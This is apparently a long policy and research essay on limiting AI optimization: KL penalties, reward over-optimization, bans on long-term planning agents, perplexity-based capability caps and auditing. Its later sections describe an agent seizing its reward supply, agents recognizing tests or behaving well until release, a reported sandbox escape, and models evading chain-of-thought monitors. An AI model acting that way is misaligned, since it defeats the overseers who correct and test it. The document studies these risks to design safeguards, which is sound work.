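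Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty compares. The usual penalty compares actions, but small differences in action can add up. A car that steers very slightly further left than a careful driver at every moment takes nearly the same actions but ends up in oncoming traffic. The new penalty compares how often each system encounters each situation, using a neural network to estimate the difference. In simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and blood-sugar treatment, and in training a chatbot, this raised the true reward above the reference system's. Penalties on actions were hard to tune in some of these settings, where they either failed to prevent the damage or prevented any improvement. Results with chi-squared also depended less on the exact strength of the penalty than results with KL.

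The experiments by Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained a small Qwen model against a small proxy and judged it with a stronger reward model. To imitate heavy tails, they raised the proxy's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which exaggerates extreme scores without changing the ranking. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Under a Rényi penalty with α between 2 and 10, it mostly rose and levelled off. However, all these runs used the same penalty weight, β = 1. Because a Rényi divergence with α above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, the Rényi runs also had a heavier penalty, which may explain some of their stability.

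In a second experiment, without artificial tails, the researchers used an attack that searches for strings of tokens a reward model overrates, even if they are gibberish to a reader. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail, and an independent reward model's score rose and then fell. With α at 2 or 4, both models' scores rose and settled. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the texts they sampled, but searching for overrated text can apparently produce heavy ones.

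### A reference model is only an imitation

All these measures assume that the reference model is worth staying close to. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that the reference model predicts what trusted people would do, and that a system can stay close to it and still act in ways those people wouldn't.

Suppose a pharmacist would never recommend a certain pair of drugs together. Her answers can't fully establish this, so a model trained on them gives the recommendation a probability of 1 in 1,000. That model is still very close to her. A second model that recommends the pair equally often has a KL divergence of zero from the first. But its KL divergence from the pharmacist is infinite, because it sometimes recommends a pair she never would.

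The gap gets worse in unfamiliar situations. The argument of Cohen and colleagues has four steps:

1. A careful predictor that meets something new can exclude very little, so it has to give some probability even to actions that the people would always avoid.
2. Reinforcement learning can find those actions and amplify them.
3. Strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple to describe. "Seize control of the reward and set it to the maximum" is one.
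4. A good predictor is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour, since simple patterns so often turn out to be right.

A system could therefore behave normally until something unprecedented happens and then switch to a simple, high-scoring strategy. If the switch takes k extra bits to describe, the predictor already gives it a weight of at least 1 in 2ᵏ. The system incurs the penalty for switching only once, however long it then keeps to the new strategy. More training data helps very little. Simple unprecedented events become rarer as the data grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that they do so more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

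The proof concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program, which no real machine can do. To see whether something similar happens in practice, the researchers had a language model, Mixtral, play a student in a conversation. A second copy played the teacher, and they trained it with reinforcement learning to draw positive-sounding replies from the student. They first tried an ordinary KL penalty. Once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. So they gave the teacher a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

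The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half a point, which is better than risking a negative reply. When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the reference model, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more empty exchanges into the 256 tokens. Much of the divergence came from the first few silences. After those, the reference model also gave silence a high probability, so continuing it added almost no divergence.

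A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to an event with a chance of 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly responds with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations. The trained model therefore probably differed more from real teachers than from the reference model. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat version 85% of the time and to the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

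The experiment had only a handful of runs and used an odd reward, and the outcome was rude but not catastrophic. It supports the first, second and fourth steps of the argument. The third remains untested, because silence is simple for reasons other than its high reward.

The researchers also allowed longer conversations on the same total budget. Compared with shorter conversations, the teacher was silent roughly as often with a budget of 10 nats and more often with 20, even though the average distance per token had fallen. A developer who watches only that average would wrongly think the longer conversations were safer.

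Cohen and colleagues propose fixing the reference model by making it pessimistic. The pessimistic model keeps a set of plausible predictors and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three predictors put the drug recommendation at 1%, 0.1% and zero, the pessimistic model uses zero. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the system asks a human for help with the remaining probability. As long as one predictor in the set correctly predicts the people's behavior, staying close to the pessimistic model guarantees staying at least as close to that behavior. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a model for realistic tasks. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they could all make the same mistakes.

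### Why reasoning models dropped the penalty

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were KL-regularized. Since then, some of the best-known recipes for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have dropped or greatly weakened the penalty. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the DAPO recipe of 2025 removed it and that DeepSeek-R1 used a β of just 0.001.

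There are two good arguments for dropping the penalty. First, a program can check the final answers to mathematics problems, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. Second, a model that is learning to reason has to find solutions it would rarely have written before training, and the penalty discourages useful departures from the reference model as well as harmful ones.

A β of 0.001 is close to no penalty. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, the exact solution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). This factor is about 22,000 when β is 0.1, and a number with 435 digits when β is 0.001. Real training algorithms rescale the rewards, so these figures are only a rough guide.

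Checkable answers don't prevent over-optimization, however. Huang and colleagues used DAPO to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model past the point where its score on a set of competition problems peaked. Its score on the training problems kept rising while its competition score fell. The training score is the proxy here, and the goal is a model that solves new problems. The researchers then resumed training from the peak with different penalties, using the model at that point as the reference. Setting β at 0.1 or below only delayed the decline. Setting it at 1 prevented the decline but also any progress.

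They blame the direction of the penalty. The usual KL divergence penalises a model for writing what the reference model wouldn't, but not for failing to write what the reference model would. Suppose the reference model solves a type of problem by three methods, each a third of the time, and the new model uses only one of them. The usual divergence is log 3, or 1.1 nats. The divergence in the other direction is infinite, because the new model never uses the other two methods. In the experiment, a stronger penalty sharply reduced the usual divergence but had much less effect on the reverse one.

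Their alternative is to add one correct solution from the reference model to every group of answers the new model learns from, so that training continues to reinforce the old methods. They also reset the reference model to the current one from time to time. In their tests this prevented the decline, but resetting means the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original model, since a model that moves two nats between resets can keep adding to that distance.

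Papers from 2026 treat the KL penalty differently. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the KL term in a method for training on problems without known answers, but relies on a different safeguard, which stops the model from learning directly from its own final answers. Wang and colleagues leave the term out, and Huang and colleagues describe very small penalties as typical. The leading American companies don't publish full training recipes for their newest models, so outsiders can't tell how many of them still use a penalty or how strong it is.

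### Writing a distance into a clause

Suppose a health regulator wants to limit how far a company can optimize a chatbot that advises patients about medicines. The simplest clause would require the engineers' penalty weight, β, to be at least 0.1. But the company could set β to 0.1 and multiply every reward by ten. Only the ratio r/β affects the result, so the chatbot would behave as though β were 0.01 with the original rewards. The clause therefore has to limit the distance from the reference model directly.

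"No more than 2 nats" is still far from complete. If it means 2 nats per token, a 300-token answer may move 600 nats from the reference model, which is effectively no limit. If it means an average over all prompts, the company can leave the model unchanged on 99% of them and move it 200 nats on the rest, which might be the questions about opioids. The clause has to apply to each prompt separately and cover the complete answer, or the whole conversation if the chatbot holds long ones.

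It also has to identify the reference model, preferably by requiring the company to deposit a copy. Otherwise the company can reset the reference every month. And it has to cover the finished product as well as the training. A company could train a model that stays within 2 nats and then show patients the best of 16 drafts, which moves the answers up to 1.8 nats from the trained model. A fuller version might read:

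> For each prompt in the annex, the KL divergence from the new system's complete answers to those of the model deposited on 1 March shall not exceed 2 nats. The new system's answers are those that patients receive, after any selection between drafts.

A limit of 2 nats is hard to justify. The distance at which quality peaks depends on the reward model and the training method, so the limit could be too strict for one chatbot and too lax for another. It would also allow an answer with a 1 in 10,000 chance under the reference model to appear up to 28% of the time. For dangerous advice that the regulator can name in advance, such as doubling a dose of a blood thinner, a separate limit on how often it may appear would be far stronger than any limit in nats. The distance limit would then be a backstop for bad advice that nobody thought to list.

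The clause would sometimes forbid improvements too. Suppose the deposited model refuses only once in 1,000 times when asked how to misuse a prescription. Training it to refuse every time makes refusal 1,000 times as likely, a move of 6.9 nats on that prompt. Under the clause, the company's model would have to keep giving the dangerous answer some of the time. The regulator could avoid this by exempting refusals, or by accepting a deposited model only if it already refuses what it should.

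## Proposed limits on the most advanced AI systems

A regulator can order a delivery platform to change its software after riders get hurt, but some researchers, companies and politicians worry that far more capable AI systems could prevent people from correcting them, so they want limits in place beforehand. In 2024, five researchers proposed a ban on capable agents that plan far ahead. In September 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill against superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability) and against systems with certain "precursor" traits. Two months later, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to capability.

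### Agents that plan far ahead

Developers who train an agent by reinforcement learning control its supply of reward. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that this gives the agent a reason to take that control away from people. If people might withhold the reward, an agent that maximizes it does better by securing the supply for itself, provided it gets the opportunity.

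Suppose a research agent can earn up to one point a day and its ordinary work earns 0.9. It could instead spend 30 days, without any reward, preparing to take over the computer that awards the points. If the takeover works, it gets the full point every day from then on. If it fails, the operators switch the agent off. For an agent that counts rewards over the next T days and has a chance p of succeeding, the expected totals are:

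- ordinary work: 0.9·T
- takeover: p·(T − 30)

With a 95% chance of success, the takeover benefits the agent only if T, how far ahead the agent looks, is more than 570 days. With a 99% chance, 330 days is enough. An agent that looks one week ahead would never try it, and neither would one whose chance of success is 90% or less, however far ahead it looks.

Cohen and colleagues propose banning developers from building long-term planning agents that are "sufficiently capable". They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those that it expects to serve a goal better over a long time horizon. They also propose government control of the resources needed to build such agents, and mandatory reporting.

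The definition also covers systems that don't use reinforcement learning. A program that searches for ways to keep a railway profitable for 50 years would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off. The power-seeking theorems support this by showing that many decision rules favour keeping options open under most objectives.

### Agents that can pass a safety test

Cohen and colleagues think that tests are unlikely to uncover the dangerous tendencies of a sufficiently capable agent, so testing each agent and allowing the safe ones may not be an adequate alternative to a ban. A test can only show what an agent would do with a real chance to escape control by giving it one, which is dangerous. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) lists some ways a dangerous agent could pass. It might recognize the test and behave well, behave well until a date by which its developers will have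 released it, or misbehave only when its supervisors aren't looking.

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is dangerous. A dangerous agent would have a 99% chance of recognizing each test and would misbehave only in tests it didn't recognize. If the agent passes 100 tests, the inspector should lower the estimate to about 4%. If a dangerous agent would have a 99.99% chance of recognizing each test, the same record lowers the estimate only to 9.9%.

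Current agents still misbehave where developers can see it, so tests are worth running now. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). But it is hard to tell when testing has stopped working, because a dangerous agent that is careful produces the same results as a harmless one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that as models improve, they will become more aware that they are being evaluated.

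### How long is "long"?

The ban has to specify a number of days, and the takeover example suggests that no single number is right. A limit of one year would remove the incentive to attempt a takeover for an agent with a 95% chance of success, but not for one with a 99% chance. Developers could also lengthen the horizon without meaning to. Suppose a company rewards an agent for each day's work separately, and the agent leaves notes for the next day's run. If the company then starts to reward notes that prove useful later, the agent has a reason to plan for later days.

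The argument about reward also assumes that an agent trained on a reward ends up pursuing that reward, which isn't certain, as Turner and Tadepalli noted about their own theorems. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests might only learn habits that usually pass them. This weakens the prediction that a given agent will try to seize its reward, but it doesn't show that the agent is safe, since nobody would know what it was pursuing instead.

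*AI Agents Should be Regulated* proposes regulating agents according to how far they operate autonomously. Such a rule might let an agent take 50 actions before a person must approve the next. Inspectors can count actions more easily than they can determine how far ahead a neural network plans. But the number of actions is a poor measure of risk, since 50 searches of a library catalogue are less risky than one bank transfer. Another option is to allow capable agents but limit how far ahead training rewards them for planning, which Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind found promising.

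### OpenAI's yardstick

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would apply whatever the system's planning horizon, and could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

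They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed this measure eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next in a text. Testers take a text that the model hasn't seen and record the probability it gives to each token that actually follows. Then:

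loss = average of −log(probability of the actual token)

perplexity = exp(loss)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to OpenAI figures listed in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

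These small differences add up over a long text. Over 1,000 tokens, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the model about 10⁶⁵ times as likely to reproduce the text exactly, so a limit would have to be precise to the second decimal place.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he asks developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

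Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls their essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because Pachocki names a range in which he expects surprises, but a company can't break a limit that has no number. It is also unclear how perplexity would show a model's ability "relative to people", since it compares the model's predictions with a text, not with anything people do.

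Pretraining teaches a model to predict a huge amount of text by lowering its loss. A limit on loss is therefore almost literally an instruction not to push an objective too far, like the targets that satisficing systems use. The reason for stopping is different from the one in the delivery apps' case. The apps pushed speed until riders suffered, whereas the worry about pretraining is what else a model can do once it predicts text that well.

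### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on it, partly because it does not measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning.

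Kaplan's examples, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compare OpenAI models on pretraining loss and on Anthropic's index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on a capability index. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores on the index rose from 130 to 140.

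OpenAI's record shows the same problem over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models became much more capable. Loss has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3, so it may be a better guide to progress in 2026 than it was in 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph could be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

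Kaplan also argues that developers can change the measured loss by changing the training mix or the format of the test. Losses per token are also hard to compare because companies split text into tokens differently. If two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.2, but one treats the word as a single token and the other splits it in two, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.6. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for. They are right about tokens, since testers can divide by the number of characters instead. But each company also tests on its own private code, and Kaplan says only the slopes of the two curves can be compared.

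Deliberate manipulation would be harder to correct. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate model, because it also depends on how confident each model is. Take a set of yes-or-no questions:

| | Correct answers | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 99.9% | 2.0 |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 1.65 |

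Model A is right more often, but it looks less capable because it is almost certain even when it is wrong. A company could therefore stay within a limit by making its model overconfident during the test. It could do this by rescaling the model's probabilities with a single number, which doesn't change the answer the model ranks first, and then undo the change afterwards.

Until now, companies have wanted the lowest loss they could get, so they had no reason to inflate it. A limit would give them one, which is another example of Goodhart's law. Davidmanheim accepts that intentional sabotage would be trivially easy but thinks perplexity is otherwise harder to game than most of the alternatives.

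### More reinforcement learning

Kaplan's remaining objection is the most relevant to optimization. He argues that if a limit stopped companies from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which The Rupture Brief quotes him as saying "may be a more dangerous path".

A limit meant to make AI safer could leave companies with a slightly less capable model that they train much harder on a score. The over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured came from optimizing a model for a reward, and the incentive that Cohen and colleagues fear has the same source. Three of the latter group, Cohen, Bengio and Russell, also helped find that a KL penalty can fail to keep a trained model close to what trusted people would do.

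However, better pretraining could make models harder to monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. For example, a monitor might catch a model that needs two pages of notes to plan a cyberattack, but not one that can plan it without writing anything down.

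On this view, the perplexity limit makes more sense as protection for chain-of-thought monitors than as a general limit on capability. It would keep models dependent on reasoning that people can read until something better replaces the monitors, which is close to the milestone Pachocki suggested. Whether this works depends mainly on whether written reasoning stays informative when companies respond to the limit with much more reinforcement learning. If training rewards a model only for its results, its written reasoning may not show what it is doing.

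Anthropic proposes using several measures together, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also wants outside evaluators inside the companies. Adding measures would make it harder for companies to game the limit by shifting effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, but would also give them more to argue about when the measures give different results.

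Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects to any pause based on the capability of finished models. He argues that researchers would keep finding better training methods during the pause, so capability could jump when it ended. He would rather cap computing power, which would limit the effort spent on building a system but not the effort the system later spends on its task.

### The superintelligence bill

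Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with the listed precursor traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, the magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the bill would cover far more than future systems. Governor Newsom vetoed California's AB 1064 over a similar concern that it was too broad.

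Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Kaplan likewise writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Either rule would need to define recursive self-improvement, since programmers already use AI to help write the code that trains its successors. Kaplan's would also need to define oversight, including whether a person who approves 400 changes in an afternoon is overseeing them.

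A ban on recursive self-improvement prohibits an activity, regardless of how hard the system pursues its objective. It covers both an AI that makes its successor 2% cheaper to run and stops there, and one that keeps redesigning successors for as long as it can find improvements. To restrict the second specifically, a list of traits would need an entry such as "continues to acquire resources after meeting its target". A statute could include that entry, but it would work only if the system had a stated target.

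### Capability and how hard a system pursues a goal

The takeover example shows how a capability cap differs from mild optimization. Over 1,000 days, ordinary work earns the agent 900 points, while attempting a takeover with a 95% chance of success earns 921.5 on average. A capability cap helps if it keeps the chance of success at 90% or below, and a limit on the planning horizon helps if it keeps the horizon below 570 days. Mild optimization changes neither the agent's chance of success nor its horizon, but makes it pass up the extra 21.5 points. An agent aiming for an average of 880 to 910 points would reject the takeover, but one that accepts any plan above 850 could still choose it.

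A system can therefore pass either test and fail the other. The software that set Chinese delivery deadlines in 2019 would fall within any limit on general capability. It couldn't write a sentence, let alone exceed human ability, and perplexity in OpenAI's sense doesn't apply to it. But it shortened deadlines until riders had to break traffic law to meet them.

Conversely, a mild system can use a model that breaks a capability limit. Suppose companies agree not to build models with a loss below 0.70, and a hospital plans its nursing rotas with a model at 0.69. The hospital's program has the model generate rotas that fill 95% to 97% of shifts, takes the one closest to last month's and stops.

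There is still a case for restricting that model, because its mildness comes from the hospital's program. Anyone who obtains the model can replace the target range with an instruction to maximize, and an operator under pressure in a bad winter might do the same. By contrast, changing one line could not give the delivery software the ability to take over its operator's computers. A capability cap therefore protects against people who remove the other limits, which no rule about targets can do by itself.

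However, the cap does nothing about harm from systems below it, and if Kaplan is right, it might make them optimize harder. The ban on long-term planning agents would probably not cover either example, since delivery software plans less than an hour ahead and a nursing rota covers about a month.

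## What an auditor can check

A delivery platform or AI company that promises to limit its optimization knows far more about its software than the people the promise protects. An outside auditor can read the developer's descriptions of the system, inspect the training records, collect outputs, or measure what happens to riders, viewers and patients. The developer's descriptions are the easiest to check but provide the weakest evidence.

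### What the developer wrote down

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document their systems' objectives. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the technical documentation for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, must state "what the system is designed to optimise for" and how much each parameter matters. Developers must also explain why their performance metrics suit the system, which in effect means justifying their proxies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* has nearly the same wording for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and agents.

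A European platform's dispatch software would probably count as high-risk, because the law's list of high-risk systems includes those that allocate tasks to workers based on their behaviour. The list doesn't include ordinary video feeds.

Developers of general-purpose models have had to record an objective since August 2025. For high-risk systems, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this duty to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A platform that launches its dispatch software in November 2027 therefore doesn't have to record an objective, and if it later doubles the weight on speed, it can argue that the design hasn't changed significantly.

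Few people are allowed to read the documentation. For high-risk systems, national authorities and the bodies that certify such systems can read it, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request it through those authorities. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 53* gives access on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Developers of open-source models don't have to provide this documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. All the bodies given access must keep the documentation confidential.

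Companies that build products on a general-purpose model receive a shorter list of information, set out in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. The list doesn't include what the developer trained the model to maximize, so it gives a hospital that builds a rota program on such a model no right to that information.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form with one box for the training stages, main design choices, objective and parameters, with a recommended length of 400 words. The sample answer describes a model that learns to predict the next word and then trains on human preferences "to align the model with human values". This phrase describes the hoped-for result but doesn't identify the proxy used in training. To look for over-optimization, an auditor would need to know which reward model scored the answers, how strong any penalty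 was, how far the model moved and why training stopped when it did. The sample includes none of this, so it is about as informative as Ele.me's entry in China's algorithm registry.

A vague answer still has some value, because companies that sign the code must keep old versions of the form until ten years after a model's launch. An authority can then compare what a company wrote with what its training code did.

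Access to that code depends on the type of system. For high-risk systems, authorities get the documentation and data sets in full, but the source code only if other checks have failed or proved insufficient. For general-purpose models, *Article 92* of the EU AI Act has, since August 2026, let the AI Office test the model itself when the documents are not enough. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says this access may include the model's weights (its learned numbers), its source code and everything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission can also order a company to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This matters because a company that sees the test questions can train its model to answer them well.

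### Objectives that nobody designed

A statement of what a system is "designed to" optimize can be true even if the system actually optimizes something else. In a 2023 example from the SEC, the US securities regulator, an investment adviser's software compares funds by cost, but it has the latest, lower costs for the adviser's own funds and outdated, higher costs for identical funds from other firms. The software then favours the adviser's funds, even if nobody intended it. The adviser could still truthfully report on a form that the software is designed to find the cheapest fund.

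An auditor can learn more by asking about parameters. In a case settled in 2022, the SEC alleged that an adviser had set the share of cash in its "no fee" portfolios at a level that guaranteed revenue for an affiliated company. Anyone asked to explain the relevance of that parameter would have had to mention the revenue or lie.

The SEC proposed that brokers and advisers find such conflicts of interest and either eliminate them or neutralize their effects. It thought disclosure might not work, because an accurate description of software that keeps learning would be long, technical and soon out of date. The trading app Robinhood had argued in 2021 that conflicts of interest are nothing new in finance and that investors can cope with those that firms disclose. This argument is reasonable for a commission printed on a statement, but less convincing for an app that learns which notification makes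 each customer trade.

The proposal's definition of optimizing was contentious. According to the law firm Dorsey, it covered any method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". A tool that only forecasts would therefore count, even if it optimized nothing. Another law firm, Willkie, gave a private equity adviser's Excel spreadsheet as an example of what the definition could cover. The definition was deliberately broad, because a narrow one would invite firms to relabel their optimizers as forecasting tools, but as a result the rule would have applied to much of what a finance firm does with a computer.

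In June 2025 the SEC withdrew the proposal together with 13 others. Its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), says any future rule would need a new proposal.

### Reading the training records

Training records show what the developer did, not just what it intended. For a model trained by reinforcement learning, an auditor would want four figures at regular intervals: the proxy score, the score on a test not used in training, the penalty weight β, and the KL divergence from the reference model. The proxy score alone is of little use. In the runs by Huang and colleagues, it rose steadily while the model got worse at new problems, so a company that disclosed only that score would appear to have an improving model.

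Nobody can calculate the KL divergence exactly for long answers, because there are far too many possible answers. Engineers estimate it from a sample:

1. Draw an answer from the trained model.
2. Run the answer through both models and note the probability that each gives to every token.
3. Add up the logarithms for each model and subtract the reference model's total from the trained model's.
4. Repeat with many answers and take the average.

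If the trained model's total log-probability for an answer is −40 and the reference model's is −46, that answer contributes 6 nats to the measured distance between the models. An auditor can't check this distance if the company has deleted the reference model. The Commission can demand an old model if the company still has it, but the ten-year rule covers only the forms, so it doesn't require the company to keep the weights.

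The sample also has to be large enough. If individual answers typically differ from the average by 5 nats, 400 answers give an estimate accurate to about half a nat. Checking a limit that applies separately to each of 1,000 prompts would take 400,000 answers, which is a lot for an outsider with an ordinary account but not for an evaluator running the models directly.

### When the estimate misleads

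Engineers often replace the simple average in step 4 with a formula that gives smoother results during training. Let r be the reference model's probability for an answer divided by the trained model's. The simple average uses −log r. Huang and colleagues tested two alternatives:

- half the square: ½(log r)²
- the corrected ratio: r − 1 − log r

Neither can be negative, whereas −log r often is for a single answer. But both can mislead an auditor. Imagine a chatbot whose reference model warned about drug interactions in 20% of its answers. After training, it does so in only 0.01%, and otherwise the two models write alike. The true divergence is 0.22 nats. An auditor who draws 100 answers from the trained model will see no warning 99% of the time, and will get these estimates:

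| Formula | No warning in 100 answers | One warning in 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Half the square | 0.025 | 0.31 |
| Corrected ratio | 0.023 | 20 |

The corrected ratio is right on average over a huge number of samples, but here it almost always gives a tenth of the true distance and occasionally gives 90 times too much. Half the square is wrong even on average, though Huang and colleagues cite a proof that it still pushes the model in the right direction during training. Because a formula that is sensible for training can be a poor choice for an audit, an audit rule should specify the formula.

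An evaluator with both models can avoid much of this problem. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a single token determines whether the chatbot gives a warning, the evaluator can read the probability of a warning directly from each model, 20% for one and 0.01% for the other, and calculate the 0.22 nats from one answer.

The evaluator should also draw answers from the reference model. About 20 in 100 would contain the warning, and from each of these the evaluator could see that the trained model gives the warning 2,000 times less often. The divergence in this direction is 1.3 nats, six times the usual figure, and it reflects the drop in warnings, which patients would care about.

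The records can also mislead in simpler ways. Resetting the reference model returns the recorded distance to zero. The records may also describe a different model from the one customers use, because companies often add hidden instructions or make the wording less random before release. The company writes the records itself, but an auditor can check for false entries by recalculating a random sample from saved copies of the model. If 5% of the entries are false, a sample of 60 will include at least one false entry about 95% of the time.

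### How many clean answers are enough

Someone with only an ordinary account can still count failures. If an event has a probability of p in each answer, the chance of seeing none in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the event is rarer than p, the auditor needs that chance to be 5% or less, which leads to the same rule of thumb as for the dispatchers' schedules:

n ≥ log(0.05)/log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

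| Claim | Answers needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Rarer than 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Rarer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Rarer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| Rarer than 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

A single failure raises the third figure to about 47,000. Stopping early is risky because a short test can miss rare failures. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers, a test of 3,000 answers will miss it 74% of the time. At a million answers a day, the same chatbot would do so 100 times a day.

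The answers must also resemble real use. Testers find failures faster with deliberately difficult questions, but they can't use the results to estimate the failure rate for ordinary customers. For an agent, one "answer" has to be a whole task, because failures may begin only after dozens of sensible steps, as they did in BioBlue. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested, so a clean record is weaker evidence of how they behave with real customers than these figures suggest.

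A limit relative to ordinary behaviour is harder to check than a fixed one. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make a harm at most ten times as likely as it is in the base distribution. To confirm this, the auditor needs to know that the harm isn't too common in the system's output or too rare in the base distribution. If 30,000 schedules by human dispatchers contain no disaster, the true rate could be 1 in 20,000 or zero, and if it is zero, the limit allows the system no disasters. The auditor would have to keep collecting schedules until they included several disasters, and nobody would want to wait for the worst harms to happen that often.

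### Comparing outputs

An auditor can check some limits with far fewer samples by changing one thing and seeing whether the output changes. The New York and California laws restrict the use of a child's viewing history. An auditor could open two children's accounts with the same settings, watch skateboarding on one and make-up on the other, and compare the next 50 videos. If the feeds differ more than those of two accounts with identical histories, the platform is probably using the history. The auditor doesn't need to see the code or know the platform's objective.

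An auditor can sometimes test a limit on search in a similar way. A chess program limited to looking two moves ahead should usually miss winning sequences of five moves. If it finds nearly all of them, either it is searching further than allowed or it has learned to recognise the patterns without searching, and the auditor can't tell which from the outputs alone.

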